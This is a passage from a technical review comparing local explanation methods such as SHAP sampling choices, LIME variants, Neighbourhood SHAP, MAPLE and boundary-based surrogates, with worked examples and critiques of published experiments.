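*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives an example with two features that are always equal. Suppose x₁ records whether an applicant has a job and x₂ records whether a salary arrives in an account at the bank. In the data, half of applicants have both and half have neither. The model is f = x₁, so it never uses x₂.

For an applicant with both, f is 1 and the average output is 0.5, so the two features share a difference of 0.5. Under marginal sampling, revealing x₂ never changes the expected output, so x₂ gets 0 and x₁ gets 0.5. Under conditional sampling, revealing x₂ first also reveals that x₁ is 1, which raises the expected output by 0.5, while revealing it second adds nothing. The average over the two orders is 0.25, so x₂ gets half the credit even though the model doesn't use it.

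Now consider a second model, h = 10x₂ − 9x₁. It returns the same outputs as f for all the applicants in the data:

| | f = x₁ | h = 10x₂ − 9x₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Output for neither, (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Output for both, (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Output for a job but no salary at the bank, (1, 0) | 1 | −9 |
| Marginal credit for x₁ and x₂ | 0.5 and 0 | −4.5 and 5 |
| Conditional credit for x₁ and x₂ | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.25 and 0.25 |

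The right explanation depends on the question. An applicant scored by model f might ask whether moving their salary to another bank would lower their score. It would not, so marginal sampling correctly gives x₂ zero credit. If a regulator asks whether people with salaries at the bank get higher scores, the answer is yes, and conditional sampling reflects this.

For model h, the marginal credits of −4.5 and 5 reflect a conflict between the features that affects no applicant in the data. Frye and colleagues consider such behaviour irrelevant and argue that two models with identical outputs on real data should get identical explanations. But if a new applicant has a job and a salary paid elsewhere, h returns −9, and the marginal explanation would have shown this risk. Whether the behaviour matters therefore depends partly on whether the model will receive inputs that break the pattern in the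 existing data.

Janzing and colleagues argue that an explanation should treat the model's inputs as causes of its output. A program can change one input without changing the others, even if the quantities they represent are related in the world. On this view, outputs for unusual combinations of inputs are part of the function being explained, and only marginal sampling measures the effect of each input.

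Frye and colleagues reply that a model can depend on information without using the feature that records it. They compared two neural networks that predicted income from census data and agreed on 98.5% of people. Marginal sampling gave sex no importance in one of them, while conditional sampling gave similar explanations for both. An auditor looking for discrimination would want to know that the two networks treat people almost identically, even if one doesn't respond to the entry for sex.

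### What the experiments can settle

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice depends on the application. In one test, they trained a linear model to predict deaths from four features of 25,535 people, leaving out body mass index. Conditional sampling still gave body mass index some credit because it is correlated with features the model uses.

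They then tested two cases, one that should favour each approach. For a model of loan defaults, they ranked each applicant's features by their Shapley values and set the top ones to their average values. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. For cancer biology, they took real measurements of 1,000 genes and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They found more of the 40 genes with the conditional ranking.

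The loan result was nearly certain in advance, because in a linear model a feature's marginal Shapley value is its coefficient times its distance from the average. That is how much the model's score changes when the feature moves to the average. Janzing and colleagues use the same formula as the correct answer in their experiments, so marginal sampling was bound to do well. Frye and colleagues define the correct answer by how the data arose, which favours conditional sampling. These experiments show what each approach measures, but they don't establish which one a user should want.

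Chen and colleagues think it is usually better for an explanation to be true to the model, since its purpose is to explain the model. They also found that when they trained a model that spreads its coefficients across correlated features, marginal sampling recovered the important genes about as well as conditional sampling. Training this model took seconds, while the conditional sampling calculations took six hours.

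Neither marginal nor conditional sampling fully shows an applicant what to change in real life. If more education leads to a higher income, taking a course changes both features. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) points out that marginal sampling misses this indirect effect, while conditional sampling can also pass credit backwards, from an effect to its cause.

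Ease of understanding may also matter. In the user study in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts gave the highest clarity rating to the version that samples every missing feature independently, although it creates the most unrealistic inputs. Conditional sampling also needs a model of the data, and *ExplainerPFN* (2026) notes that errors in that model carry over into the explanation.

The dispute is different for LIME, because a regression can separate the effects of correlated features. If every sample in the job and salary example were realistic, x₁ would always equal x₂, and any two coefficients that add up to 1 would fit f perfectly. LIME's ridge penalty would then make the two coefficients equal, for both f and h. But if even a few samples had a job without a salary at the bank, a regression without a penalty would return exactly 1 and 0 for f, and −9 and 10 for h. A linear surrogate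 fitted to realistic samples therefore needn't give credit to unused features, if the features sometimes differ and the model is close to linear in the neighbourhood.

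## What changes when the neighbourhood follows the data?

When the neighbourhood follows the data, the explanation relies more on realistic inputs, and a feature's reported effect can change size or sign. Some methods use the data to generate the perturbations, and others use the data to measure how far each perturbation is from the instance. Changing only the distance measure doesn't make the perturbations more realistic.

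### Real cases as the neighbourhood

*DLIME* (Zafar and Khan, 2019) avoids unrealistic perturbations by fitting the surrogate to real cases from the training data instead of perturbed samples.

The program first groups the training cases by hierarchical clustering, which starts with each case as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two most similar clusters. It uses the largest gap between successive merges to choose how many clusters to keep. To explain an instance, it finds the nearest training case, takes every case in the same cluster, and fits a linear regression to f's outputs on them. Repeated runs give identical explanations because no step is random.

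Zafar and Khan trained a random forest and a neural network on each of three medical datasets, covering breast cancer, liver disease and hepatitis. For each model, they explained one randomly chosen instance ten times and compared the selected features using the Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the Jaccard index. LIME's average distance ranged from 9% for the forest on the breast cancer data to 58% for the neural network on the same data, while DLIME's was 0 in every case.

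The zeros follow from DLIME's deterministic design, and LIME would get them too with a fixed random seed. The longer journal version, *Deterministic Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Stable Explainability* (2021), acknowledges that a fixed seed removes the randomness but argues that real cases are still better because random samples can differ greatly from the original data. It also reports that DLIME is more faithful and more stable than LIME.

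DLIME's neighbourhoods are not very local, however. The procedure chose two clusters for all three medical datasets, so each neighbourhood was a large part of the training data. If the clusters roughly match the two diagnoses, the surrogate for a benign case is fitted mostly to benign cases, and f may hardly vary across them. Small datasets also leave few cases for each regression. Only 80 hepatitis cases had no missing values, and 64 of them were used for training, so an average cluster had 32 cases for a regression on about 20 features. The clustering and the search for the nearest case also use Euclidean distance, so irrelevant features and curved data can still distort the neighbourhoods.

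Shankaranarayana and Runje (2019) also object in *ALIME* that a black-box model may have memorised its training cases, in which case its outputs on them don't show how it treats new ones.

### Generating new realistic cases

A program can instead estimate the distribution of the data and sample new cases from it. A kernel density estimate does this by placing a narrow Gaussian on every training case and averaging the Gaussians. To sample near an instance, the program picks a nearby training case and adds noise. If the noise is small enough, the samples follow the curves and correlations in the data.

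Pachón-García, Hernández-Pérez and colleagues (2023), in *SurvLIMEpy*, use only part of this idea. Their package explains models that predict the time until an event, such as a death. It takes the amount of noise from a kernel density estimate but adds it to the instance itself, independently for each feature. This centres the neighbourhood on the instance but ignores correlations. For n training cases and p features, the noise on each feature has a standard deviation of b times that feature's own, where

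b = [4 / (n(p + 2))]^(1/(p + 4))

With 1,000 training cases, the bandwidth b is 0.32 for 2 features, 0.56 for 10 and 0.91 for 100, so with many features the neighbourhood is almost as wide as the data. The rule is designed to estimate a density well, not to keep an explanation local.

A variational autoencoder is a neural network that learns to compress each case into a short list of numbers, called its code, and to turn codes back into cases. The program creates a neighbourhood by adding noise to the instance's code and decoding the results. In the earlier example of an illness whose two measurements trace a horseshoe, an ideal code would be the patient's position along the curve. Decoding a slightly changed code would then give a patient slightly earlier or later in the illness, rather than one in the empty space inside the horseshoe.

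MeLIME, a generalisation of LIME published in 2020, lets the user choose between such samplers. In *On Locality of Local Explanation Models*, Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues (2021) note that methods of this kind predict f more accurately than LIME close to the instance, and attribute this to tabular LIME's wide neighbourhood.

CALIME, another variant of LIME, learns from the data which features influence which, then generates samples by drawing the causes first and the effects from them. If income influences spending, for example, it draws an income and then a level of spending consistent with it. This avoids many implausible combinations if CALIME has found the right relationships.

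Realistic samples make it harder to separate the effects of related features. If income and spending have a correlation of 0.9, the variance of each coefficient is about 5.3 times (1/(1 − 0.9²)) what it would be for independent samples with the same spread and errors, so the program would need about five times as many queries for the same precision. On the horseshoe, narrowing the neighbourhood makes this worse, because a short piece of the curve is nearly straight and the two measurements change almost in proportion. The regression can then estimate how f changes along the curve, but not how much each measurement contributes.

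### Distance between codes

ALIME uses the data to change the distance instead of the sampling. Shankaranarayana and Runje draw one large set of points from a Gaussian in advance, so they don't have to sample again for each instance. They also train a denoising autoencoder on the training data, which learns to restore each case after noise is added to it. To explain an instance, ALIME encodes it and the sampled points with the autoencoder, then keeps the points whose codes are closest to the instance's. It weights these points by exp(−D), where D is the distance between codes, and fits a ridge regression.

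The ALIME paper tested its method on the same three disease datasets as DLIME, explaining a neural network with one hidden layer. The baseline was a version of LIME that weights points by exp(−D), where D is the distance between feature values, instead of using the package's default weighting. On all three datasets, ALIME had a higher R² and a smaller error at the instance being explained. Its coefficients also varied less over ten runs on one randomly chosen instance. The paper reports these results only in graphs. The R² values were computed on different neighbourhoods, and the error measures the fit at only one point, so neither result shows that ALIME describes the same region better.

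An autoencoder's distance can also rank unrealistic points as close. In the earlier example of income and spending with a correlation of 0.9, suppose a linear autoencoder compresses each pair to one number. The best code is proportional to their sum. The rare combination (1, −1) gets the same code as the average, (0, 0), so its distance from the average is zero and its weight is 1. The far more common combination (1, 1) is √2 away and gets a weight of 0.24. Under the Mahalanobis distance, (1, 1) is closer to the average than (1, −1).

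This happens because the autoencoder learns to discard whatever varies little in real data, including the differences that make a point unrealistic. A longer code would discard less, but Shankaranarayana and Runje don't give the length of theirs, so it's unclear how much this affects their results. A program could reduce the problem by also checking how well the autoencoder reconstructs each point, since it would reconstruct (1, −1) as (0, 0).

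In *Using Decision Tree as Local Interpretable Model in Autoencoder-based LIME*, Ranjbar and Safabakhsh (2022) keep ALIME's weights but replace the linear surrogate with a decision tree. They report better stability and local fidelity than ALIME.

### Comparing clouds of points

Aslansefat, Hashemian and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining black boxes with a SMILE*, compare groups of points instead of single points. For tabular data, SMILE draws N perturbations from a Gaussian around the instance, then surrounds each one with a cloud of M further points that are closer together. It averages f's outputs over each cloud and measures how far the cloud is from a similar one around the instance. The weight of each perturbation is exp(−WD²/σ²), where WD is the Wasserstein distance. For one feature, this is the area between the two cumulative distributions:

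WD = ∫ |F₁(x) − F₂(x)| dx

Here F₁(x) and F₂(x) are the shares of each cloud's points with values up to x.

If two clouds have the same shape, this area equals the distance between their centres. For tabular data, SMILE's weights should therefore be close to weights computed from the absolute difference in each feature, plus some sampling noise.

Averaging the outputs makes more difference, because it smooths out sudden jumps in f. It also widens the neighbourhood. For the cubic f(x) = x³ − 3x at x = 0, an effective neighbourhood with a standard deviation of 0.5 gave a slope of −2.25. If the output at each point is also averaged over a cloud with a standard deviation of 0.3, the slope becomes −1.98, the same as for an ordinary neighbourhood with a standard deviation of √(0.5² + 0.3²), or 0.58.

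For images, SMILE hides superpixels as LIME does but compares the images themselves. If it compares the distributions of pixel values, shifting a striped pattern by one pixel leaves the distance at zero. This avoids the problem with Euclidean distance described in the previous section, but scrambling all the pixels would also leave the distance at zero.

Aslansefat and colleagues compared the methods on one photograph of a dog. They scored how well the highlighted area matched the dog, subtracting any highlighted background. SMILE scored 0.583, and LIME and BayLIME both scored 0.508. When they took the strength of the highlighting into account, LIME scored slightly higher than SMILE (0.0289 versus 0.0282). SMILE took four to five minutes and LIME about one. One photograph isn't enough to establish which method is better in general, and a good match with the dog doesn't prove that the network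 relied on the dog.

Comparing distributions is more useful when the output is a distribution, as with a language model that can give many answers to one prompt. *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (Dehghani, 2025) extends the method to such models. The new version alters the words of a prompt, measures how far the distribution of outputs moves, and fits a linear surrogate that relates this movement to the words. It weights each altered prompt by its similarity in meaning to the original. In one example, the prompt asks an image editor to make the weather snowy, and the edited images show snow when the altered prompt contains "snowing" but not otherwise. The distance between outputs is the surrogate's target, while a separate distance between prompts defines the neighbourhood.

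### Rewriting a text instead of deleting words

LIME's text version deletes words, which often leaves broken sentences. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) instead marks some words for replacement and uses a large language model to fill those gaps, leaving every other word unchanged. Each set of gaps produces exactly one new text, so the surrogate can relate the change in f to the words that changed.

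Half of the 20 rewrites should keep the original prediction and half should reverse it. For the second kind, the program prefers to replace words that already seem important, such as strong sentiment words, and forbids synonyms. It then weights each rewrite by the average of two similarities:

π = ½ · (word overlap + similarity of meaning)

Both are cosine similarities, the first between word counts and the second between sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent each text's meaning.

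Mihaila and colleagues tested the method on a BERT classifier for each of three tasks, with 50 texts per task. SST-2 contains film reviews, HateXplain contains hateful or offensive posts, and CoLA contains ungrammatical sentences. They measured how well each explanation's ranking of words matched the words that people had marked as important. A score of 1 is a perfect match and 0.5 is what random rankings would get:

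| Method | SST-2 | HateXplain | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

Integrated Gradients uses the classifier's internal workings, and LLiMe lets a language model paraphrase the text freely. LIME-LLM scores highest on every task.

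LIME's scores are suspiciously low, though. Reversing its ranking on CoLA would give 0.745, better than any method in the table. Noise from broken sentences would pull the score towards 0.5. Because LIME's score is far below that, the comparison may have mishandled the sign of LIME's coefficients or the class they refer to. Mihaila and colleagues also give LIME's default width as 0.75, while the package scales up distances for text and uses a width of 25. If they used 0.75 with the scaled distances, a 20-word sentence with one word deleted would get a weight of 0.003, and the ridge penalty would largely determine the coefficients. The reported 34% to 135% improvement over LIME is therefore hard to interpret.

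The case for averaging the two similarities is also weak. The paper states that the average consistently improves the results, but it was best only on HateXplain. Word overlap alone scored higher on CoLA (0.622), and similarity of meaning alone scored higher on SST-2 (0.697).

A more basic difficulty is that the replacement words determine what the coefficients measure. Suppose a classifier gives "The film was terrible" a 0.95 probability of being negative, and gives these (invented) probabilities to altered versions:

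| Altered text | Probability of negative | Apparent effect of "terrible" |
|---|---|---|
| The film was | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| The film was awful | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| The film was great | 0.03 | 0.92 |

The replacement plays the same role as the grey pixels that cover part of an image. The language model chooses it, and this choice affects which words seem important. Mihaila and colleagues warn that the language model's stylistic or demographic biases could make explanations unfair, particularly for dialects and less common varieties of a language.

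Their test might not reveal such a bias, because it measures agreement with people instead of with the classifier. Suppose the classifier relies on a name that people consider irrelevant. A language model with the same bias as those people might rarely replace the name, and the explanation could then match their markings but miss the name's influence on the classifier.

### KernelSHAP's weights don't measure closeness

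People can easily mistake the weights in KernelSHAP's regression for a kernel based on distance. For a perturbation that keeps s of d′ features, Tan and colleagues write the weight as

π = (d′ − 1) / [ C(d′, s) · s · (d′ − s) ]

where C(d′, s) is the number of ways to choose s features from d′. With ten features, the weights compare as follows with those of tabular LIME at its default width:

| Features kept | Features replaced | KernelSHAP weight | LIME weight |
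|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.0014 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 9 | 0.1 | 0.45 |

KernelSHAP weights inputs so that the regression's coefficients equal the Shapley values, not by how close the inputs are to the instance. With ten features, it gives an input with nine features replaced the same weight as an input with one replaced. An input with five replaced gets about 70 times less weight than either, even though it is closer to the instance than the input with nine replaced.

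Tabular LIME gives a sample less weight as more of its features change, but it ignores how far each feature moves. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues point out that, for an instance at (1, 1, 1), it can therefore give more weight to (1, 1, 10000) than to (1, 2, 2).

### Neighbourhood SHAP

Ghalebikesabi and colleagues make Shapley values more local by changing where the replacement values come from. Ordinary marginal SHAP gives equal weight to all the reference cases that supply these values, while Neighbourhood SHAP gives more weight to those that resemble the instance. If S is the set of known features, the expected output is

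v(S) = Σ wᵢ · f(x_S, rᵢ) / Σ wᵢ, with wᵢ = exp(−Dᵢ² / (2σ²))

where x_S holds the instance's values for the known features, rᵢ holds reference case i's values for the unknown ones, and Dᵢ is the distance between the instance and the reference case on the unknown features. The paper omits the 2, so its widths are √2 times those here.

They illustrate the change with a model of two features:

f(x₁, x₂) = 2x₂² if x₁ > 0, and −x₂² otherwise

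Suppose both features are independent and standard normal in the data, and x₂ is 2 for the instance. The output jumps from −4 to 8 as x₁ passes zero. When x₁ is just above zero, a small decrease would change the output greatly, but when x₁ is 2, no nearby value makes any difference. For x₁ > 0, the Shapley value of x₁ works out as

1.5 · (1 − p) · (4 + E[x₂²])

where p is the weighted share of reference cases with x₁ above zero, and E[x₂²] is the weighted average of x₂². With equal weights, p is 0.5 and E[x₂²] is 1. With a kernel width of 0.5, both depend on the instance:

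| Instance's x₁ | Ordinary SHAP value of x₁ | Neighbourhood SHAP value of x₁ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.75 | 4.35 |
| 1 | 3.75 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 3.75 | 0.002 |

Ordinary SHAP measures how much it matters that x₁ is positive compared with the population, while Neighbourhood SHAP measures how much x₁ matters compared with similar cases. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues found that LIME's value for x₁ also stayed constant on each side of zero.

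They found that a local linear surrogate could mislead here as well. When x₁ is −0.1, increasing x₂ lowers the output, with a true slope of −4. But the neighbourhood includes many cases with x₁ above zero, where increasing x₂ raises the output twice as fast. With the same kernel, the surrogate's slope for x₂ is +0.92. The Neighbourhood SHAP value of x₂ is −0.44, which has the right sign because half of its calculation keeps x₁ at the instance's own value.

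The user must still choose a width. A very large width gives ordinary SHAP. As the width shrinks, every value approaches zero, because the values add up to the difference between f(x) and the neighbourhood's average output, and very close neighbours have nearly the same output. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues suggest plotting the values over a range of widths, which needs no extra queries because only the weights change.

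"On Locality of Local Explanation Models" tests how well Neighbourhood SHAP predicts a boosted-tree model's outputs on perturbed cases near the instance. In small neighbourhoods, small widths gave lower errors than large widths, but the advantage was smaller on datasets with more features. The paper attributes this to the difficulty of measuring distances in high dimensions. It warns that Euclidean distance, which all its experiments used, can mislead there, and recommends distances learned by random forests as an alternative. Neighbourhood SHAP therefore changes which reference cases count, but still needs a suitable way to compare them.

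### An explanation that changes sign

Ghalebikesabi and colleagues explained the prediction for a hot day in a dataset of daily bike rentals. The day's normalised temperature was 0.82, compared with a median of 0.50. Ordinary SHAP gave temperature a positive value, while Neighbourhood SHAP with a small width gave it a negative one.

The hot day looks good against the whole dataset because most days are cooler and have fewer rentals. But among days within 0.05 of its temperature, warmer days had slightly fewer rentals. The correlation between temperature and rentals was +0.47 overall and −0.08 in this group. The second correlation is very weak, so it suggests more strongly that warmth stops helping than that it does harm.

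They found a larger reversal in the Boston Housing data, for a home in an area where 18.76% of residents had what the dataset calls lower status. This percentage had a correlation of −0.76 with house prices overall, but +0.15 among areas within one percentage point of the home's area. For this home, the feature's ordinary SHAP value was negative and its local value was positive.

Another of their examples changes the relative importance of features. The model returns x₃ if x₁ or x₂ is above 1, and zero otherwise. The instance has a value of 1.001 for all three features, and the reference data are spread evenly from −2 to 2:

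| Method | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.028 | 0.018 | 0.624 |
| SHAP | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.819 |
| Neighbourhood SHAP | 0.063 | 0.074 | 0.079 |

LIME and SHAP rank x₃ far above the others because it varies widely across the dataset. Near the instance, x₃ can change the output only a little, but a small decrease in both x₁ and x₂ would reduce the output to zero. The three features therefore matter about equally. Since x₁ and x₂ have identical roles, the gap between their scores, 0.063 and 0.074, must come from sampling.

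### Models that recognise unrealistic inputs

Realistic neighbourhoods also make it harder for a dishonest developer to manipulate a model's explanations. The developer can train a detector to distinguish real cases from typical perturbations, then build a model that discriminates by race when the input looks real and uses an irrelevant feature when it looks like a perturbation.

Aslansefat and colleagues used such a model to measure the share of the explanation that fell on the irrelevant feature. It was 0.996 for LIME, 0.321 for SMILE (which samples around the instance) and 0.249 for SHAP. SHAP did best, although they describe SMILE as more robust than the other two in the paper's summary.

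Ghalebikesabi and colleagues attacked their own method in a similar way, using data on whether defendants reoffend. Averaged over ten people, the irrelevant feature had no effect on Neighbourhood SHAP, and race made up a larger share of the explanation than it did under KernelSHAP. Detectors also became much worse at recognising the method's inputs as the kernel narrowed.

Suppose the data lie on a circle of radius 1 and the instance is at (1, 0). Combining the instance's first feature with the second feature of a reference case at (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 0.41 outside the circle. With a reference case only 10 degrees away, the combination is 0.015 outside, so the input is still artificial but much closer to the data. Neighbourhood SHAP uses nearby reference cases in this way, but still fills in features without regard to the known ones. It therefore largely avoids the main objection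 to conditional sampling, which is that it credits features the model doesn't use.

### The cost of relying on data

An auditor who can only query a bank's model can't run DLIME or Neighbourhood SHAP without a set of comparable cases, and privacy rules may prevent the bank from sharing its own. Tabular LIME's sampler needs only summary figures for each bin.

Even a large dataset may contain few cases similar to an unusual instance. Suppose there are 2,000 reference cases with five independent standard normal features, and the kernel width is 0.5. By the formula for the effective number of samples, an instance at the average of every feature has about 156 effective reference cases. An instance three standard deviations from the average on one feature, and at the average on the rest, has about 6. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues acknowledge that narrow kernels make explanations more variable where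 data are sparse. They suggest adapting the width to the instance, for example so that the closest 25% of cases get at most 75% of the weight. This makes explanations of unusual instances steadier but less local.

A generative sampler can always produce more cases, but in sparse regions they are guesses, because the sampler has little data there to learn from. Autoencoders and causal graphs have the same problem. Adding a second learned model also makes an odd explanation harder to diagnose, because either model could be the cause. In the tests of LIME-LLM, replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-4.1 as the rewriting model reduced the score on film reviews from 0.681 to 0.578, even though the classifier and the reviews stayed the same.

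## What changes when the neighbourhood follows the model?

When the neighbourhood follows the model, its position and shape depend on the black-box model's behaviour, and the explanation may not describe the same thing as LIME's. Some methods sample around the decision boundary, the surface where the predicted class changes. Others group inputs to which the model responds similarly, which tends to keep the boundary out of the neighbourhood.

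### Sampling around the nearest boundary

Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, tested whether LIME's surrogates follow the nearby part of the decision boundary. They generated 1,000 points in two interlocking half-moons and trained a random forest to tell them apart. The forest's boundary winds between the half-moons, so its direction varies along its length. The boundary of LIME's linear surrogate is the straight line where its output is 0.5.

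They drew this line for three instances in different parts of the data. The lines had similar slopes, although the forest's boundary ran in a different direction near each instance. Near one of them, the boundary sloped down while LIME's line sloped up. LIME had reproduced the overall division between the crescents. Laugel and colleagues conclude that features with a global influence can hide those that matter locally.

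To measure this, they drew points evenly from a Euclidean ball around the instance and compared the surrogate's output with the forest's predicted classes. They scored the match by AUC, the chance that the surrogate ranks a random point of one class above a random point of the other (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). For the three instances, LIME scored clearly worse in small balls than in large ones.

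The Local Surrogate method first looks for the closest input with a different predicted class than the instance. It draws random points from larger and larger balls around the instance until one has a different predicted class. It then samples evenly from a ball around that point and fits the surrogate there, so the sample contains both classes, which sampling around the instance can't guarantee.

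They compared Local Surrogate with LIME at its default kernel width and with LIME at a narrower width tuned for each dataset. These are the average AUC scores:

| Dataset | LIME, default | LIME, retuned | Local Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Breast cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit default | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Online news | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

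The paper reports a gain of 0.08 to 0.18 over both versions of LIME, but that range is correct only for the default version. The gain over the retuned version is 0.01 to 0.15. Narrowing the kernel achieves nearly all of the improvement on the half-moons but little of it on the other four datasets.

The size of the test balls is also unclear. The radius is a fraction of the distance from the instance to the farthest case in the data. The table's caption gives this fraction as 0.05 for every dataset, while the text gives 0.2 for the half-moons and 0.05 for the rest. This matters because a small ball may not reach the boundary, and the AUC is undefined when every point in the ball has the same class. Laugel and colleagues acknowledge that the radius can be too small, but they don't say how they handle instances with an undefined AUC in their averages.

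### Searching for neighbours on both sides

*Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2018) criticises LIME for ignoring how the model's outcomes are distributed around the instance. The paper's method, LORE, builds a neighbourhood in which the model assigns half of the inputs to the same class as the instance and half to the other class.

LORE finds neighbours with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and mutates candidates and keeps the best for the next round. One search favours nearby inputs of the same class as the instance, and a second favours nearby inputs of the other class. LORE then fits a decision tree to all of them and uses the instance's path through the tree as the explanation.

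In their example, a bank refuses a loan of 10,000 to a 22-year-old with no job and no car. The explanation has a rule for the decision and rules for reversing it:

- Refuse if the applicant is 25 or younger, has no job and wants more than 5,000.
- Grant if the applicant is over 25 and wants 5,000 or less.
- Grant if the applicant is a clerk and owns a car.

The equal split makes the neighbourhood's size depend on the instance. If the boundary is far away, the inputs of the other class must be too, so the explanation becomes less local. The tree also gives thresholds for the class, not how fast the model's probability changes.

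Guidotti and colleagues call LORE parameter-free because users don't have to set anything. The algorithm still has fixed settings, including ten generations and a mutation probability of 0.2. They also assume that LORE can query the model as often as it needs to.

### Neighbours that the model treats alike

Plumb, Molitor and Talwalkar (2018), in *Model Agnostic Supervised Local Explanations*, use a random forest to decide which training cases are neighbours. Their method, MAPLE, can also make predictions itself, but as an explainer it trains the forest to imitate the black-box model's outputs. Two cases count as neighbours in a tree if they end up in the same leaf, the group at the end of a path of splits. The weight of training case xᵢ is

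w(xᵢ, x) = (1/K) · Σₖ cₖ(xᵢ, x) / nₖ(x)

where K is the number of trees, cₖ is 1 if xᵢ shares a leaf with the instance in tree k and 0 otherwise, and nₖ is the number of training cases in that leaf. MAPLE then fits a weighted linear regression, using only the features whose splits at the top of the trees explain the most variation.

Take the bank applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 10. Suppose one tree splits income at 35, then splits those above 35 by whether their debt exceeds 20. The applicant shares a leaf with everyone who earns more than 35 and owes at most 20. A second tree splits income at 60, then splits those below 60 by whether their debt exceeds 25. With four training cases, the weights are:

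| Case | Income | Debt | Euclidean distance | Weight, first tree only | Weight, both trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 42 | 8 | 2.8 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Q | 95 | 12 | 55.0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| R | 33 | 10 | 7.0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| S | 45 | 30 | 20.6 | 0 | 0 |

In the first tree, Q gets the same weight as P, although Q earns more than twice as much as the applicant. R earns only 7 less than the applicant but gets no weight, because the split at 35 separates them. Averaging over many trees makes the weights change more gradually.

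This solves some of the problems that Euclidean distance has with two or more features. Recording income in dollars instead of thousands changes the thresholds but not the weights. Columns the model ignores should rarely produce a split, so they add little to the distance between two applicants.

However, a neighbourhood that stops where the output jumps can hide the jump. If the bank's model approved everyone who earns more than 35 and nobody else, all the cases in the applicant's leaf would be approvals, so the income coefficient would be zero even though income alone decides the outcome. A Euclidean neighbourhood could include both sides of the jump, but Plumb and colleagues note that a linear fit is inaccurate there.

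They suggest checking where the instance lies among its weighted neighbours. For an applicant who earns 36, nearly all the neighbours would earn more, and such a lopsided neighbourhood is a sign of a jump nearby. If the neighbours are roughly centred on the instance, and remain so as the feature varies, a zero coefficient more likely means the feature has no effect.

### Adapting the region to each instance

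In *MASALA* (Model-Agnostic Surrogate Explanations by Locality Adaptation), Anwar, Griffiths and colleagues (2024) also group cases by how the model behaves, but they compare slopes instead of outputs. They argue that no single kernel width suits every instance, and note that Local Surrogate may not apply to models that predict a number, since these have no decision boundary.

MASALA plots the model's predictions against each feature separately and fits a short line around every point. It then clusters points with similar lines, feature values and numbers of neighbours. This divides each feature into ranges where the trend is roughly straight. To explain an instance, it takes the training cases that share its range on every feature and fits a linear regression to the model's predictions for them.

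The researchers tested it on two models. One predicts how much longer a turbofan engine will last, from a dataset called PHM08, and the other predicts the air temperature at Heathrow, from a dataset called MIDAS. They compared it with LIME and with CHILLI, a LIME variant that draws perturbations according to the training data. The measure was the average error of the surrogate at the instance itself, for 20 test cases:

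| Method | Engine life | Temperature |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, narrowest kernel | 70.84 | 0.00 |
| LIME, widest kernel | 66.95 | 4.66 |
| CHILLI, narrowest kernel | 67.21 | 0.00 |
| CHILLI, widest kernel | 60.53 | 1.09 |
| MASALA | 35.94 | 0.50 |

MASALA has the lowest error on engine life but not on temperature, so the paper's claim of more faithful explanations holds for only one of the two. LIME's narrowest kernel fitted the temperature model almost perfectly, as a tiny neighbourhood usually allows. Surprisingly, LIME's error on engine life was exactly 70.84 at each of the three narrowest widths, which suggests that the baseline may not have run as intended. Error at a single point is also a weak measure of faithfulness, because a surrogate that always returned f(x) would score zero. Like DLIME, MASALA has no random step, so its repeated explanations were identical.

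Looking at features one at a time can miss interactions. Suppose f = x₁·x₂, where the two features are independent and symmetric around zero. At (1, 1), the output rises by 1 for each unit increase in either feature. But the plot of f against x₁ shows no trend, because the positive and negative values of x₂ cancel. The clustering therefore finds no change of slope.

Matching on every feature also gets harder as the number of features grows. The engine data have 24 features. If these were independent and MASALA cut each into two equal ranges, the roughly 34,000 training cases would be scattered among about 17 million combinations. Cases occupy far fewer combinations when features are related, but an unusual engine could still have very few neighbours.

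### Bracketing the boundary with pairs

*ABLE* (Adversarially Bracketed Local Explanation), by Khadka, Lei and colleagues (2025), is designed to locate the decision boundary more precisely. It uses adversarial attacks, which are programs that look for the smallest change to an input that alters a classifier's prediction.

ABLE creates 150 starting points by adding a little noise to the instance. An attack moves each one just far enough to change its predicted class, giving a point A. A second attack starts from A and moves just far enough to change the class back, giving a point A′. The two points lie close together on opposite sides of the boundary. ABLE then fits a logistic regression, a linear model whose output is a probability, to the 150 pairs and their predicted classes. For models with more than two classes, the second attack targets the original class, and the surrogate is a multi-class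 logistic regression.

Khadka and colleagues tried four attacks. FGSM takes a single step along the model's gradient, PGD takes several, and etDF, an enhanced version of an attack called DeepFool, computes the smallest change without a preset limit on its size. These three need the model's gradients, so they aren't black-box methods. The fourth, HopSkipJump, only needs to query the model.

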